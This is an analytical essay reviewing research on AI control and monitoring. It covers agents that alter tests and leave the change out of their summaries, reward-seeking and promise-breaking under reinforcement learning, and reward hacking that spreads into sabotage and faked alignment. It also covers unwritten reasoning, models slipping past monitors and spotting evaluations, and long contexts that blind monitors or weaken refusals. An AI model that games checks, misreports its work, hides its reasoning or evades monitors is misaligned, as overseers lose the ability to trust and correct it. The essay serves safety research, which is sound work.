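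The training doesn't require summaries to be that candid. It rewards summaries that help the agent finish the task, and the Doom summary is addressed to "the next assistant", not to a person checking the work. The agent can omit details that matter to a reviewer but don't affect the result, such as a warning it ignored, without lowering its score. If an agent alters a test, records in its summary only that all tests now pass, and then gets full marks for the task, the misleading summary receives the same positive advantage as everything else in the rollout.

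The omission can also make later work look innocent. After the summary, the agent no longer has the altered test in its context, so it may reason as if the passing tests were good evidence and tell the user that they are. A monitor that reads only this later part would find no sign of deceit, and the agent may not be deceiving anyone at that stage. To understand what happened, a reviewer needs to know both what the agent did and what was still in its context at each point.

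Repeated summaries add to the loss. With a limit of 80,000 tokens and summaries of 1,000, a task that produces a million tokens of new text needs about twelve summaries. If each had a 90% chance of preserving some early detail, the detail would have about a 28% chance of surviving all twelve. The real chance depends on the detail, and training will probably make agents better at preserving details they need than details only a reviewer would want. *ECHO* also reports that summaries lead agents to take more turns and write longer responses, which can make the full record longer.

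Developers can use summaries and still preserve the evidence by storing each original segment and linking it to the summary that replaced it, so that a reviewer can compare the two. *ECHO* treats such links as a separate requirement from making the context short enough, although it uses them to improve learning. When tool results take up most of the space, developers can instead mask those results and keep the agent's reasoning and actions in its context in full. With either method, the reviewer of a million-token task still has to search the full record.

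## What reinforcement learning does to models' aims and written reasoning

Control would matter much less if reinforcement learning reliably gave models the aims their developers intended. Companies would still want monitors to catch accidents, but few would accept slower and less useful agents to guard against sabotage. If training often produces other aims, Redwood Research has a stronger case for planning as if models are misaligned. Wentworth worries about research that looks sound but is wrong, and a model that has learned to please whoever marks its work could produce such research without wanting to harm anyone.

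Training also shapes the chain of thought, which many monitors read. A company that can't be sure of a model's aims can still be fairly safe if the model's reasoning shows what it is about to do.

### Whether a model works for its grader

A grader is the program or model that scores attempts during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that shares the developers' aims. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader internally and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can hack rewards without being reward-seeking, for instance by skipping difficult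 tests out of habit. A reward-seeking model can also behave well if the grader rewards good behaviour.

Putting the grader's wishes in the prompt would be a poor test, because a capable model may suspect a trick. The researchers instead trained the model further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers that treated some false claim as fact. One copy of the model learned that OpenAI's grader rewards a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. A second copy learned the reverse. The users' opposing preference matters, because a model that had learned only about the grader might adopt its style on the assumption that users liked it too. For a style *f*, the measure is:

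gap = (rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and users don't) − (rate of *f* when users want *f* and the grader doesn't)

If the first copy uses the style in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap.

The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither choice was better. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Testing six pairings of these four authorities, with three styles and two directions, took 36 copies of the model for each of four stages in one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

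Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late stages of training, whichever authority the grader was compared with. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to authority in general. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the growth was clear on some sets of tasks and mixed on others.

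A second experiment used honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

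The late model had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed little. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made the model keep its word. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model cared about promises. The researchers found a similar pattern in a test where the model was under pressure to falsify a report to regulators.

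This is good evidence about one training run. The method also gave mostly correct answers on models that the researchers had trained to please a particular authority. But the tasks were short, and the finished o3 had safety training that these stages lacked. The extra training on invented documents may also have changed the model in unintended ways.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), the one attempt to repeat the finding on another model, found no such effect. It applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result is hard to interpret, because they had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked. The warning is fair, but it also makes their claim harder to refute. For now, the two studies support at most the claim that reinforcement learning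 can make a model more reward-seeking, not that it usually does.

### Why some habits spread

Teun van der Weij and colleagues want to predict such changes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. A trait can be anything that some attempts show and others don't, such as altering a test.

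The simplest case follows from the policy gradient. Suppose a model shows a trait with probability *p*, and training can raise or lower *p* by adjusting a single number, the logarithm of the odds. Attempts with the trait earn an average reward of *R*₁, and attempts without it earn *R*₀. The average push on that number is then:

push = *p*(1 − *p*)(*R*₁ − *R*₀)

This is the covariance between the trait and the reward, which measures how strongly the two go together. It is small when the trait is rare, so a rare cheat spreads slowly at first and then quickly. If altering the test raises the average reward from 0.2 to 1 and the model does it once in a hundred attempts, the push is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.008. When the model does it half the time, the push is 0.2, about 25 times as strong.

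Apollo Research predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. For example, suppose every 100 attempts at one kind of task double the odds of any strategy that succeeds there. A trick that works on only one kind of task starts with odds of 1 to 100, and reward-seeking, which works on every kind, starts at 1 to 1,000. After 1,000 attempts at a single kind of task, the odds of both have doubled ten times, so the trick's odds are still ten times higher. If the 1,000 attempts are instead split evenly across ten kinds of task, each kind has its own trick, whose odds double only once, to 1 to 50. The odds of reward-seeking still double ten times, to about 1 to 1, which is some 50 times higher than the odds of any one trick.

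An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar result. Enough variety in the training could make reward-seeking dominate by the end, however rare it was at the start. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking multiplied the variety needed by about the same factor.

This argument assumes that what a model learns about reward in one setting carries over to others. If it doesn't, the odds of reward-seeking in the example also double only once for each kind of task, and the tricks remain more likely. Readers of *Physics of RL* pointed out that many harmless skills, such as arithmetic, carry over too. Varied training should favour careful debugging for the same reason it favours reward-seeking, and the outcome depends on which earns more reward and which is easier to learn.

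The prediction is still awkward for developers, because the standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson is to vary its training settings. If a model always runs to the right because the coin was always on the right, a developer can move the coin. But a model that works out what each grader rewards will also score highly in the new settings, so training in them won't correct it. The framework can help a developer notice such a trait spreading, but only if someone is measuring it.

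### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

In a November 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks also starts to misbehave elsewhere. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either through invented documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, which they chose from Anthropic's own training because cheating was possible.

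The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned, although the training had not rewarded this. When the researchers had it work on the code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat-like conversations made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

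Three remedies worked, namely preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A model that cheats against instructions probably learns that it is the sort of system that breaks rules, and having permission to cheat makes that lesson narrower.

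Inoculation prompting doesn't make the cheating itself harmless, and Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which models trained this way still generalised badly. The experiment also deliberately made cheating easy. It shows that models can go from cheating to sabotage in realistic training, but not how often this happens when a developer is trying to prevent it.

Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. In the one built on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, up from 33 in the original model. In the other, built on Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the first model at least seems to have learned something broader than how to edit tests. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*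 found in four controlled settings that some learned shortcuts spread through later training or became harder to remove. Sometimes the shortcut became more common while the model's ordinary score stayed the same or improved, so a developer watching that score would not have noticed the problem.

Good habits can also spread. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction, using realistic conversations about health, education, law and other subjects. Results improved on more than 80% of over 50 benchmarks. This is the strongest evidence in this section that developers can steer what reinforcement learning teaches. But a model could score well on an honesty benchmark either because it is honest or because it has learned that graders reward honesty. The late version of o3 also looked honest once it expected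 honesty to be rewarded.

### Seeking reward and scheming

None of these studies shows that ordinary training produces a schemer. Højmark and colleagues' measure can't distinguish a model that seeks approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it so that its developers will leave it unchanged. The sabotage in the Anthropic experiment is closer to scheming, but a single act doesn't establish that a model has a lasting plan.

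The difference matters for control. Suppose a company's coding agent has found a way to make faulty code pass its tests. If it cares only about its score on this task, it will use the trick whenever it expects to get away with it, including in a test the company set up to catch it, unless it recognises the test. If it is scheming, it may do honest work for months and save its one serious attempt for when the stakes are high. The company will probably catch the first agent early and learn from it, but may have no warning from the second.

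The essay *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode* argues that models which want reward only within the current attempt may be easier to control than schemers. To take over, such a model would have to succeed within one attempt or cooperate with copies that have different interests. It would also have no reason to behave well just to stay in use. According to the essay, a model that wants reward beyond the current attempt is much more dangerous, and training may do little to weed it out.

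Monitoring may work better on a reward-seeking model than on a well-meaning but careless one. A monitor is a grader in the broad sense, so a model that cares about the monitor's verdict has a reason to do what the monitor approves of. But if the monitor can't tell a sound experiment from a misleading one, the model will aim for what looks right. The protection also ends when the model concludes that nobody is checking, or that the check no longer affects its reward.

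Reward-seeking might not last, either. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how one copy of a model could pick up a more ambitious aim during long work, perhaps by chance or because seeking reward makes little sense once training is over. That copy could then pass the aim to others through shared notes or memory. The aim could arise without anyone training for it, and it may need to arise only once. This scenario is hypothetical, and another Redwood essay, *Fitness-Seekers*, says it is far from certain that reward-seekers and similar models will arise at all, partly because inoculation prompting lets a well-meaning model score almost as well as one that seeks reward.

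The evidence on aims supports people who worry about models that please their graders more than it supports people who expect early schemers. It also makes the two worries harder to separate. A model that does whatever scores well would give a safety team research the team likes, which is close to what Wentworth fears. It would also pass the alignment tests that might have persuaded the company that controls were unnecessary.

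### Why written reasoning is informative

A chain of thought is useful evidence because current models need it for hard problems. To produce one token, a standard model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the layers before it. A model with 100 layers can therefore take about 100 steps in sequence before it writes a token. It can then read back the intermediate results it has written and continue from them. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the longest possible sequence grows to around 500,000 steps. If a harmful plan takes more steps than the model can complete before writing a token, some of the plan has to pass through the text, where a monitor can read it.

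In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitoring a model's written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Early results were encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reading the reasoning was substantially more effective than looking only at actions and answers in almost every setting it studied, and that models that thought for longer tended to be easier to monitor.

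The usual training rewards only the result, so nothing in it requires the written reasoning to be complete or accurate. A harmful act that takes little thought may leave no trace in the text. Højmark and colleagues examined transcripts from two stages of o3. The model wrote about its grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts it took such an action without writing about the grader.

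Anthropic has found similar gaps in its models. According to Højmark and colleagues, a detector that reads the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training attempts, including cases where the prompt hadn't mentioned grading and the model hadn't written about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell, which suggests that the representation influenced what the model did.

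### What makes it less reliable

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues measured two things that should affect monitorability, rather than monitorability itself. The first is how much a model can do without writing any reasoning. As this ability improves, the model has less need to write its plans down. The second is controllability, meaning how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning should contain. As controllability increases, the written reasoning becomes weaker evidence, because its contents depend less on what the task forces the model to write.

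Better pretraining raised the first. Developers judge pretraining by perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( −average of log *p* )

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to 1/4 lowers its perplexity to 4. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining could reason better without writing out their reasoning. One plausible reason is that much ordinary text gives an answer without the working, so a model that predicts such text well has learned to do some of the working internally.

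draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of the same relationship. This is uncomfortable, because lower perplexity is close to what developers mean by a better pretrained model. They can't easily give up the side effect without giving up the improvement.

Some changes in architecture had the same effect. A looped model, for example, runs its text through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so four passes through 100 layers allow 400 steps in sequence instead of 100. The essay cites a news report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped model.

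Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could both increase models' control over their written reasoning. This is a change from a few months earlier. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little such control, and treated this limitation as reassuring. The earlier monitorability study had also found that reinforcement learning, at the scale then in use, did not seem to meaningfully harm monitorability.

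These results conflict less than they appear to. A model can become somewhat better at controlling its reasoning and still be easy to monitor, because it started from a low level and rarely has reason to use the ability. OpenAI acknowledges that both measures are imperfect proxies, but it states plainly that models' reasoning will become harder to use for monitoring as they become more intelligent. OpenAI published this despite its commercial interest in scaling, and half of the causes it found are unrelated to reinforcement learning.

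### The UK government's tests

Since Taylor and colleagues published their 25-expert study in May 2026, UK AISI has used its pre-release tests of frontier models to track the properties that monitorability depends on. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The clearest change is in what models can do without writing out their reasoning. According to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra worked without writing and solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty and cover only mathematics, but a nearly sevenfold increase is too large to be explained by rough estimates. If Astra is a looped model, as reported, the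 increase also fits what OpenAI found about architecture.

Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers asked them to, but they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do anything similar unasked. For now, long reasoning remains harder for a model to control than short reasoning, which is somewhat reassuring for companies whose agents work for hours.

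Monitors that read only actions also did worse. In a weakly protected test environment, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off got past such a monitor in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of rounds, so it succeeded in about 16% of rounds overall. The monitor caught nearly all of the attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

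Models also seem more aware of being evaluated. UK AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model seeks reward, considering that possibility could change the evaluation's result.

When Astra came out, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) observed that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. A company would have trouble telling how much of each it was seeing. If its monitors flag half as many incidents as a year ago, the agents may be behaving better, or the monitors may be missing more. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend toward harder-to-monitor models will reverse by itself.

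### Keeping reasoning readable

The simplest proposal is not to train the written reasoning directly. If training rewards a chain of thought for being short, polite or tidy, the text may change while the thinking behind it stays the same. For this reason, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, OpenAI has committed not to put direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, an issue brief from an industry body, recommends the same as a general norm.

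Avoiding training pressure on written reasoning has drawbacks. Long reasoning is expensive, and developers can save money by penalizing every token, as Cursor does. Some researchers also think that rewarding good reasoning step by step could make models safer, and the brief accepts that this might be worth some loss of monitorability. The brief doesn't recommend that companies publish their models' reasoning, because public readers would create pressure to clean it up. But keeping the reasoning private also prevents outsiders from using it to check a company's account of its own models.

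The brief also recommends that developers prefer architectures that can't do long reasoning without writing it down, at least until other ways of inspecting a model are as informative. This would protect the main reason for trusting the written reasoning. It may also be the hardest recommendation to follow, because if looping makes a model better at the same cost, a developer that refuses to use it falls behind those that do. GPT-6 Astra may already be an example of this.

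A company can instead use a smaller model and let it reason for longer. OpenAI found that this could match the ability of a larger model that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. However, it takes more computing power. If the smaller model costs a fifth as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens, the job costs twice as much, and a reviewer has more to read. The extra expense may be justified for a task that could do serious damage, but it probably isn't for most of a company's coding.

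Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, want to repair the reasoning instead of only protecting it. They add a stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty about the output after reading the reasoning

Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to approve or reject a request, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the model's reasoning lets the reader predict the decision with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning has supplied about 0.53 bits of information. The method needs no human labels or monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular monitor.

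The method improved monitorability in all three models the researchers tried it on, each of which had become less monitorable in a different way. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning nobody had degraded. The results are promising, but the researchers had set up the models for the purpose. Reasoning that predicts an action can still leave out the motive, which a monitor needs in order to detect scheming. The method also rewards the chain of thought directly, so a developer would have to decide whether it breaks the rule about leaving reasoning alone.

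Measurement has the fewest drawbacks of these proposals. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to report scores on standard tests of monitorability and use them when choosing between designs, even if that sometimes means giving up a small gain in ability. draganover asks every frontier developer to publish, as OpenAI has, how its models' unwritten reasoning improves as their perplexity falls. With figures like these, a company could estimate before a large training run how much reasoning its next model will be able to do without writing it down, and replace monitors that depend on written reasoning before they stop working.

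## Whether a model can read a long record reliably

Candid reasoning helps a monitor only if the monitor detects what it reveals. Suppose a coding agent takes 900 steps over a day. At step 212 it writes that it has changed a test so that faulty code will pass, and it never mentions the change again. Although the whole transcript fits in the monitor's context window, the monitor may still miss that sentence, depending on how models retrieve information from long texts and on what else the transcript contains.

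Context windows are now long enough for many such transcripts. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro has accepted a million tokens since February 2024, and by March 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI offered the same length. But models that accepted the same amount of text differed widely in how reliably they could use it.

### How attention works

A language model takes information from earlier text through a calculation that researchers call attention. For each token it processes, the model gives every token it can see a score for how relevant that token looks. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, then takes a weighted average of the information stored at those tokens:

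result = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Each *v* is a list of numbers representing what the model has stored at one token. The weights come from the softmax function:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)]

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of token *i*. Because the function is exponential, a token that scores 10 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one that scores 0.

Suppose a single token holds the answer and scores 10. Its weight depends on how many other tokens there are and what they score:

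| Number of other tokens | Score of each | Weight of the relevant token |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | −5 | 0.97 |

Only the length changes in the first three rows. Each irrelevant token gets little weight, but a million of them together reduce the relevant token's weight to 0.02, so the average consists almost entirely of irrelevant information. With 100,000 other tokens, the relevant token's weight is 0.18 if the others score 0 and 0.97 if they score −5. So length does little harm in this calculation when the extra text looks clearly irrelevant.

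A token that scores close to or above the relevant one reduces its weight much more than a low-scoring token does. Replacing one of the tokens scoring −5 with one that scores 10 lowers the relevant token's weight from 0.97 to 0.49. Adding about 3.3 million tokens at −5 would have the same effect. If the replacement scores 12 instead, the relevant token's weight falls to 0.12.

A model can make up for a text's length by giving relevant tokens higher attention scores. To keep an attention weight of 0.96 while the number of other tokens, all scoring 0, grows from 1,000 to a million, the relevant token needs a score of about 17 instead of 10, or only 2.3 more points for each tenfold increase in length. But a longer text is also likely to contain irrelevant tokens that score higher by chance. If the irrelevant scores vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 1,000 is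 typically about 3.2 and the highest of a million about 4.9.

### What a real model does differently

A real model does this calculation many times for each token. Every layer has several attention heads, each with its own scores, so a token that gets little weight in one head may get most of the weight in another. A model with 100 layers and 64 heads per layer would compute 6,400 weighted averages per token. Later layers use the results of earlier ones, which lets the model find a passage in stages. A model that reasons in writing can also copy an important sentence into its reasoning, so that the sentence is close to where the model needs it.

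The example is therefore too simple to predict when a particular model will fail. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) measured attention in five small open models while they looked up a fact. The eight heads that attended most to the fact in a short text gave it an average of 0.51 to 0.77 of their attention, depending on the model. When many similar statements surrounded the fact, the same heads gave it 0.17 to 0.31.

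In one of the models, the answer barely suffered until the share fell to about 0.35, and then it got worse quickly. Other models had different thresholds. A drop in weight from 0.96 to 0.5 might therefore make no difference to a real model's answer, while a drop from 0.35 to 0.18 could ruin it.

Across 126,473 trials, the attention left on the fact explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the models' answers worsened, while the length of the text explained 2% to 8%. Attention therefore predicted failure better than length did, but Liu didn't alter the attention to test whether it causes failure.

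### Length or competition

A year earlier, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They took short problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge and put irrelevant text between the evidence and the question. In the simplest task, the model read the values of 50 variables, then several thousand tokens of essays, then a request to add three of the variables.

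In separate runs, the researchers asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any difference from the original as a failure. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly when the essays lengthened them to 30,000 tokens, but it still answered them with 24.2% lower accuracy than the short versions. On the addition task, its accuracy started at 96% and fell 59 points within 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell only 8 points.

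The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. With 30,000 spaces, Llama still lost 48 points on the addition task. Putting the evidence directly before the question didn't prevent the decline either. The researchers then masked the filler, so the model couldn't attend to it but the evidence and question were as far apart as before. At 30,000 masked tokens, both open models they tested lost at least 7.9 points on every task, and Llama lost 50 points each on addition and programming.

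Larger models mostly did better in the test with blank spaces. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the variables perfectly at every length, and Gemini's score on school mathematics rose by 6.2 points at 30,000 spaces. A Claude model's score on general knowledge fell by 67.6 points to 14.6%. Guessing would give about 25% on these four-option questions, so the model may often have given no usable answer instead of choosing a wrong one.

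Liu used a simpler task. The text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a question about the river's code. Liu changed only the filler, keeping the sentence's position and the text's length the same. The filler was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing (more sentences about secret codes, some of which gave the river a different code). In a third version, Liu masked the filler as Du and colleagues had done.

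The results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 32,000 tokens differ enormously:

| Filler | Accuracy | Typical probability of the right code, compared with a short text |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral and visible | 96–99% | Almost unchanged |
| Neutral and masked | 48–54% | About 30% |
| Competing | 11–21% | Under 1% |

The accuracy figures for neutral filler cover all three kinds of filler, but the probabilities are only for random numbers. The accuracy range for competing filler covers lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Three of the other four models also performed well with neutral filler up to 4,000 tokens, but OLMo-2-1B fell to 91% accuracy at 2,048 tokens.

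Masking the filler hurt the model's performance much more than leaving it readable. Liu argues that masking may cause failures by leaving a long gap in the text's numbered positions, which does not occur in training. Blank spaces are also a poor substitute for ordinary text. On general-knowledge questions, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of blank spaces. These results weaken the two experiments that Du and colleagues used to argue that length alone does harm.

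Liu's own test also has a weakness. When the text gives the river two codes, nothing in it indicates which one is right, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. Guessing explains only part of the loss, though. With one rival code in a text of 2,048 tokens, an even guess would have cut the right code's probability to about half its earlier value, but the model cut it to about a quarter.

An agent's transcript contains many contradictory statements, but their order usually shows which is current. A file's contents change as the agent edits it, and a test may fail thirty times before it passes. Models also have trouble identifying the current statement. Earlier research that Liu cites found that old values interfere with recalling the latest one, and that accuracy falls towards zero as updates accumulate. If an agent restored a safety check and later removed it again, a monitor could wrongly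 conclude that the check was still in place.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because they mostly test different abilities. Liu tested whether models could find a fact, whereas the models Du and colleagues tested could usually find the evidence but then failed to use it. Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning, and repeated the masking test on general-knowledge questions, finding a similar loss of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens.

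The two papers do conflict over whether masking measures the effect of length, and Liu's argument is stronger. But Du and colleagues' first experiment used visible, ordinary essays, so Liu's objection to masking doesn't apply to it. The essays may have interfered slightly with the model's work on the problems, though probably less than a second secret code would. Neither paper shows how well a current model reasons across several hundred thousand tokens of visible, neutral text, which would be the most useful result for anyone choosing a monitor.

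As a remedy, Liu recommends removing duplicates and contradictions before the model reads the text. That is risky in a transcript, because a contradiction may be the evidence a reviewer needs. Du and colleagues instead have the model recite the relevant passages and then solve the problem from those alone. On school mathematics problems accompanied by 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised the score of Mistral 7B, another small open model, from 35.5% to 66.7%. A monitor could likewise copy out suspicious steps and judge them separately, but it would first have to find them in the long transcript.

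### Similar passages and indirect questions

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma has a commercial interest in finding that long contexts work badly, because it works on retrieval, which picks out relevant text so that a model has less to read. But it published its code, and its results fit those of researchers without that interest.

In most of the tests, Chroma hid a sentence, called a needle, in a long collection of essays or scientific papers. One needle said that the best writing tip the narrator had received from a college classmate was to write every week. Chroma then added similar sentences, called distractors, such as one about a tip from a college professor to write every day. One distractor lowered the models' performance, and four lowered it further. Distractors did more harm in longer texts.

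When they failed, Claude models tended to respond that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. If a monitor can't find an answer, people might have more cases to check. A confident wrong answer is worse if the monitor mistakes a dangerous action for a similar harmless one.

Performance fell faster with length when the question had less in common with the needle, the passage needed to answer it. This matters for monitoring because a reviewer's question rarely resembles the evidence. For example, a reviewer might ask whether the agent exceeded its authority, when the evidence is a short command that changes who can open a folder and contains no reference to authority.

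Chroma also found that models did better when it shuffled the sentences around the needle than when it left the essays in order. It couldn't explain why. If the same is true of transcripts, a model may find it harder to spot an unusual step when the steps around it are in order.

In a more realistic test, models answered 306 questions about past conversations. They saw either the full history, averaging about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, averaging about 300 tokens. Every family of models did better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering raised their scores on both versions, but a gap remained. However, someone had already selected the relevant passages for the short version, and that selection is most of a monitor's work.

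Chroma attributes the declines to length because it kept the needle and the question the same. Liu's objection also applies here, since adding essays adds sentences that might compete with the needle. Whether length or competing sentences cause the declines may not matter much to a company buying a monitor, because its transcripts will get longer and contain more competing sentences.

### Where the evidence is

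Earlier models also had trouble with information in the middle of a text. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2024 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, described this effect and gave it its name. It would be a serious fault in a monitor, because most of a long transcript is in the middle.

The effect of position has become less consistent. Chroma placed its needle at 11 positions and found no notable difference in performance between them. But when it asked models to copy a long series of identical words with one odd word in it, they placed the odd word most accurately if it came near the start. So whether position matters depends on the task, and a company can't assume that a weakness in one test will appear in another.

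For an agent, distance from the instructions may matter more than whether they are in the middle of the text. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added irrelevant text either before or after an agent's task. Performance fell more slowly when the text came before the task, which kept the task close to the agent's work. They suggest that during training, models rarely have to attend across such large gaps.

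An agent told at the start not to touch the live database may therefore touch it 200,000 tokens later, even if it has no unintended aim. A monitor that reads only the recent steps would miss the violation because it wouldn't see the instruction.

### When length changes what an agent refuses

Context length can affect an agent's safety behavior as well as its competence. Hadeliya and colleagues tested this with AgentHarm, a set of tasks that ask agents to use simulated tools for harmful purposes, such as spreading disinformation or committing fraud. The set also includes harmless tasks for comparison. They chose the easiest versions of the tasks, which included step-by-step instructions, and added up to 200,000 tokens of filler, or 800,000 for one model.

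With 200,000 random tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its main text. GPT-5 refused most harmful requests at every length tested.

Long contexts made some agents incompetent, so a lower refusal rate didn't always make an agent more dangerous. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, although its context window was two million tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40%. Some of the extra refusals may have come from confusion and had nothing to do with safety.

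DeepSeek-V3.1 is the more worrying case. It stayed capable with up to 50,000 tokens of filler, and its scores on harmful tasks rose over that range, perhaps because it refused slightly less often. A few agents also refused only after starting work, when they might already have gathered information or used a tool.

Random tokens are unnatural filler, and coherent text did less damage to GPT-4.1-nano. All four models are also well behind today's best. The study is therefore of little use for estimating how often current agents behave this way, but it is good evidence that a refusal rate measured in short conversations may not hold in long ones. Running safety tests at the lengths agents reach in ordinary use would show whether the difference persists.

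### How the models of late 2026 score

The best models have improved quickly on at least one demanding test, MRCR. In this test, a model reads a long conversation in which the user makes several nearly identical requests, then has to reproduce the answer to a particular one, such as the third. In the version with eight such requests, the model must distinguish the right answer from very similar wrong ones as well as handle the length of the conversation.

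These scores are for texts of about 500,000 to a million tokens:

| Model | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | CodingFleet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | OpenAI |

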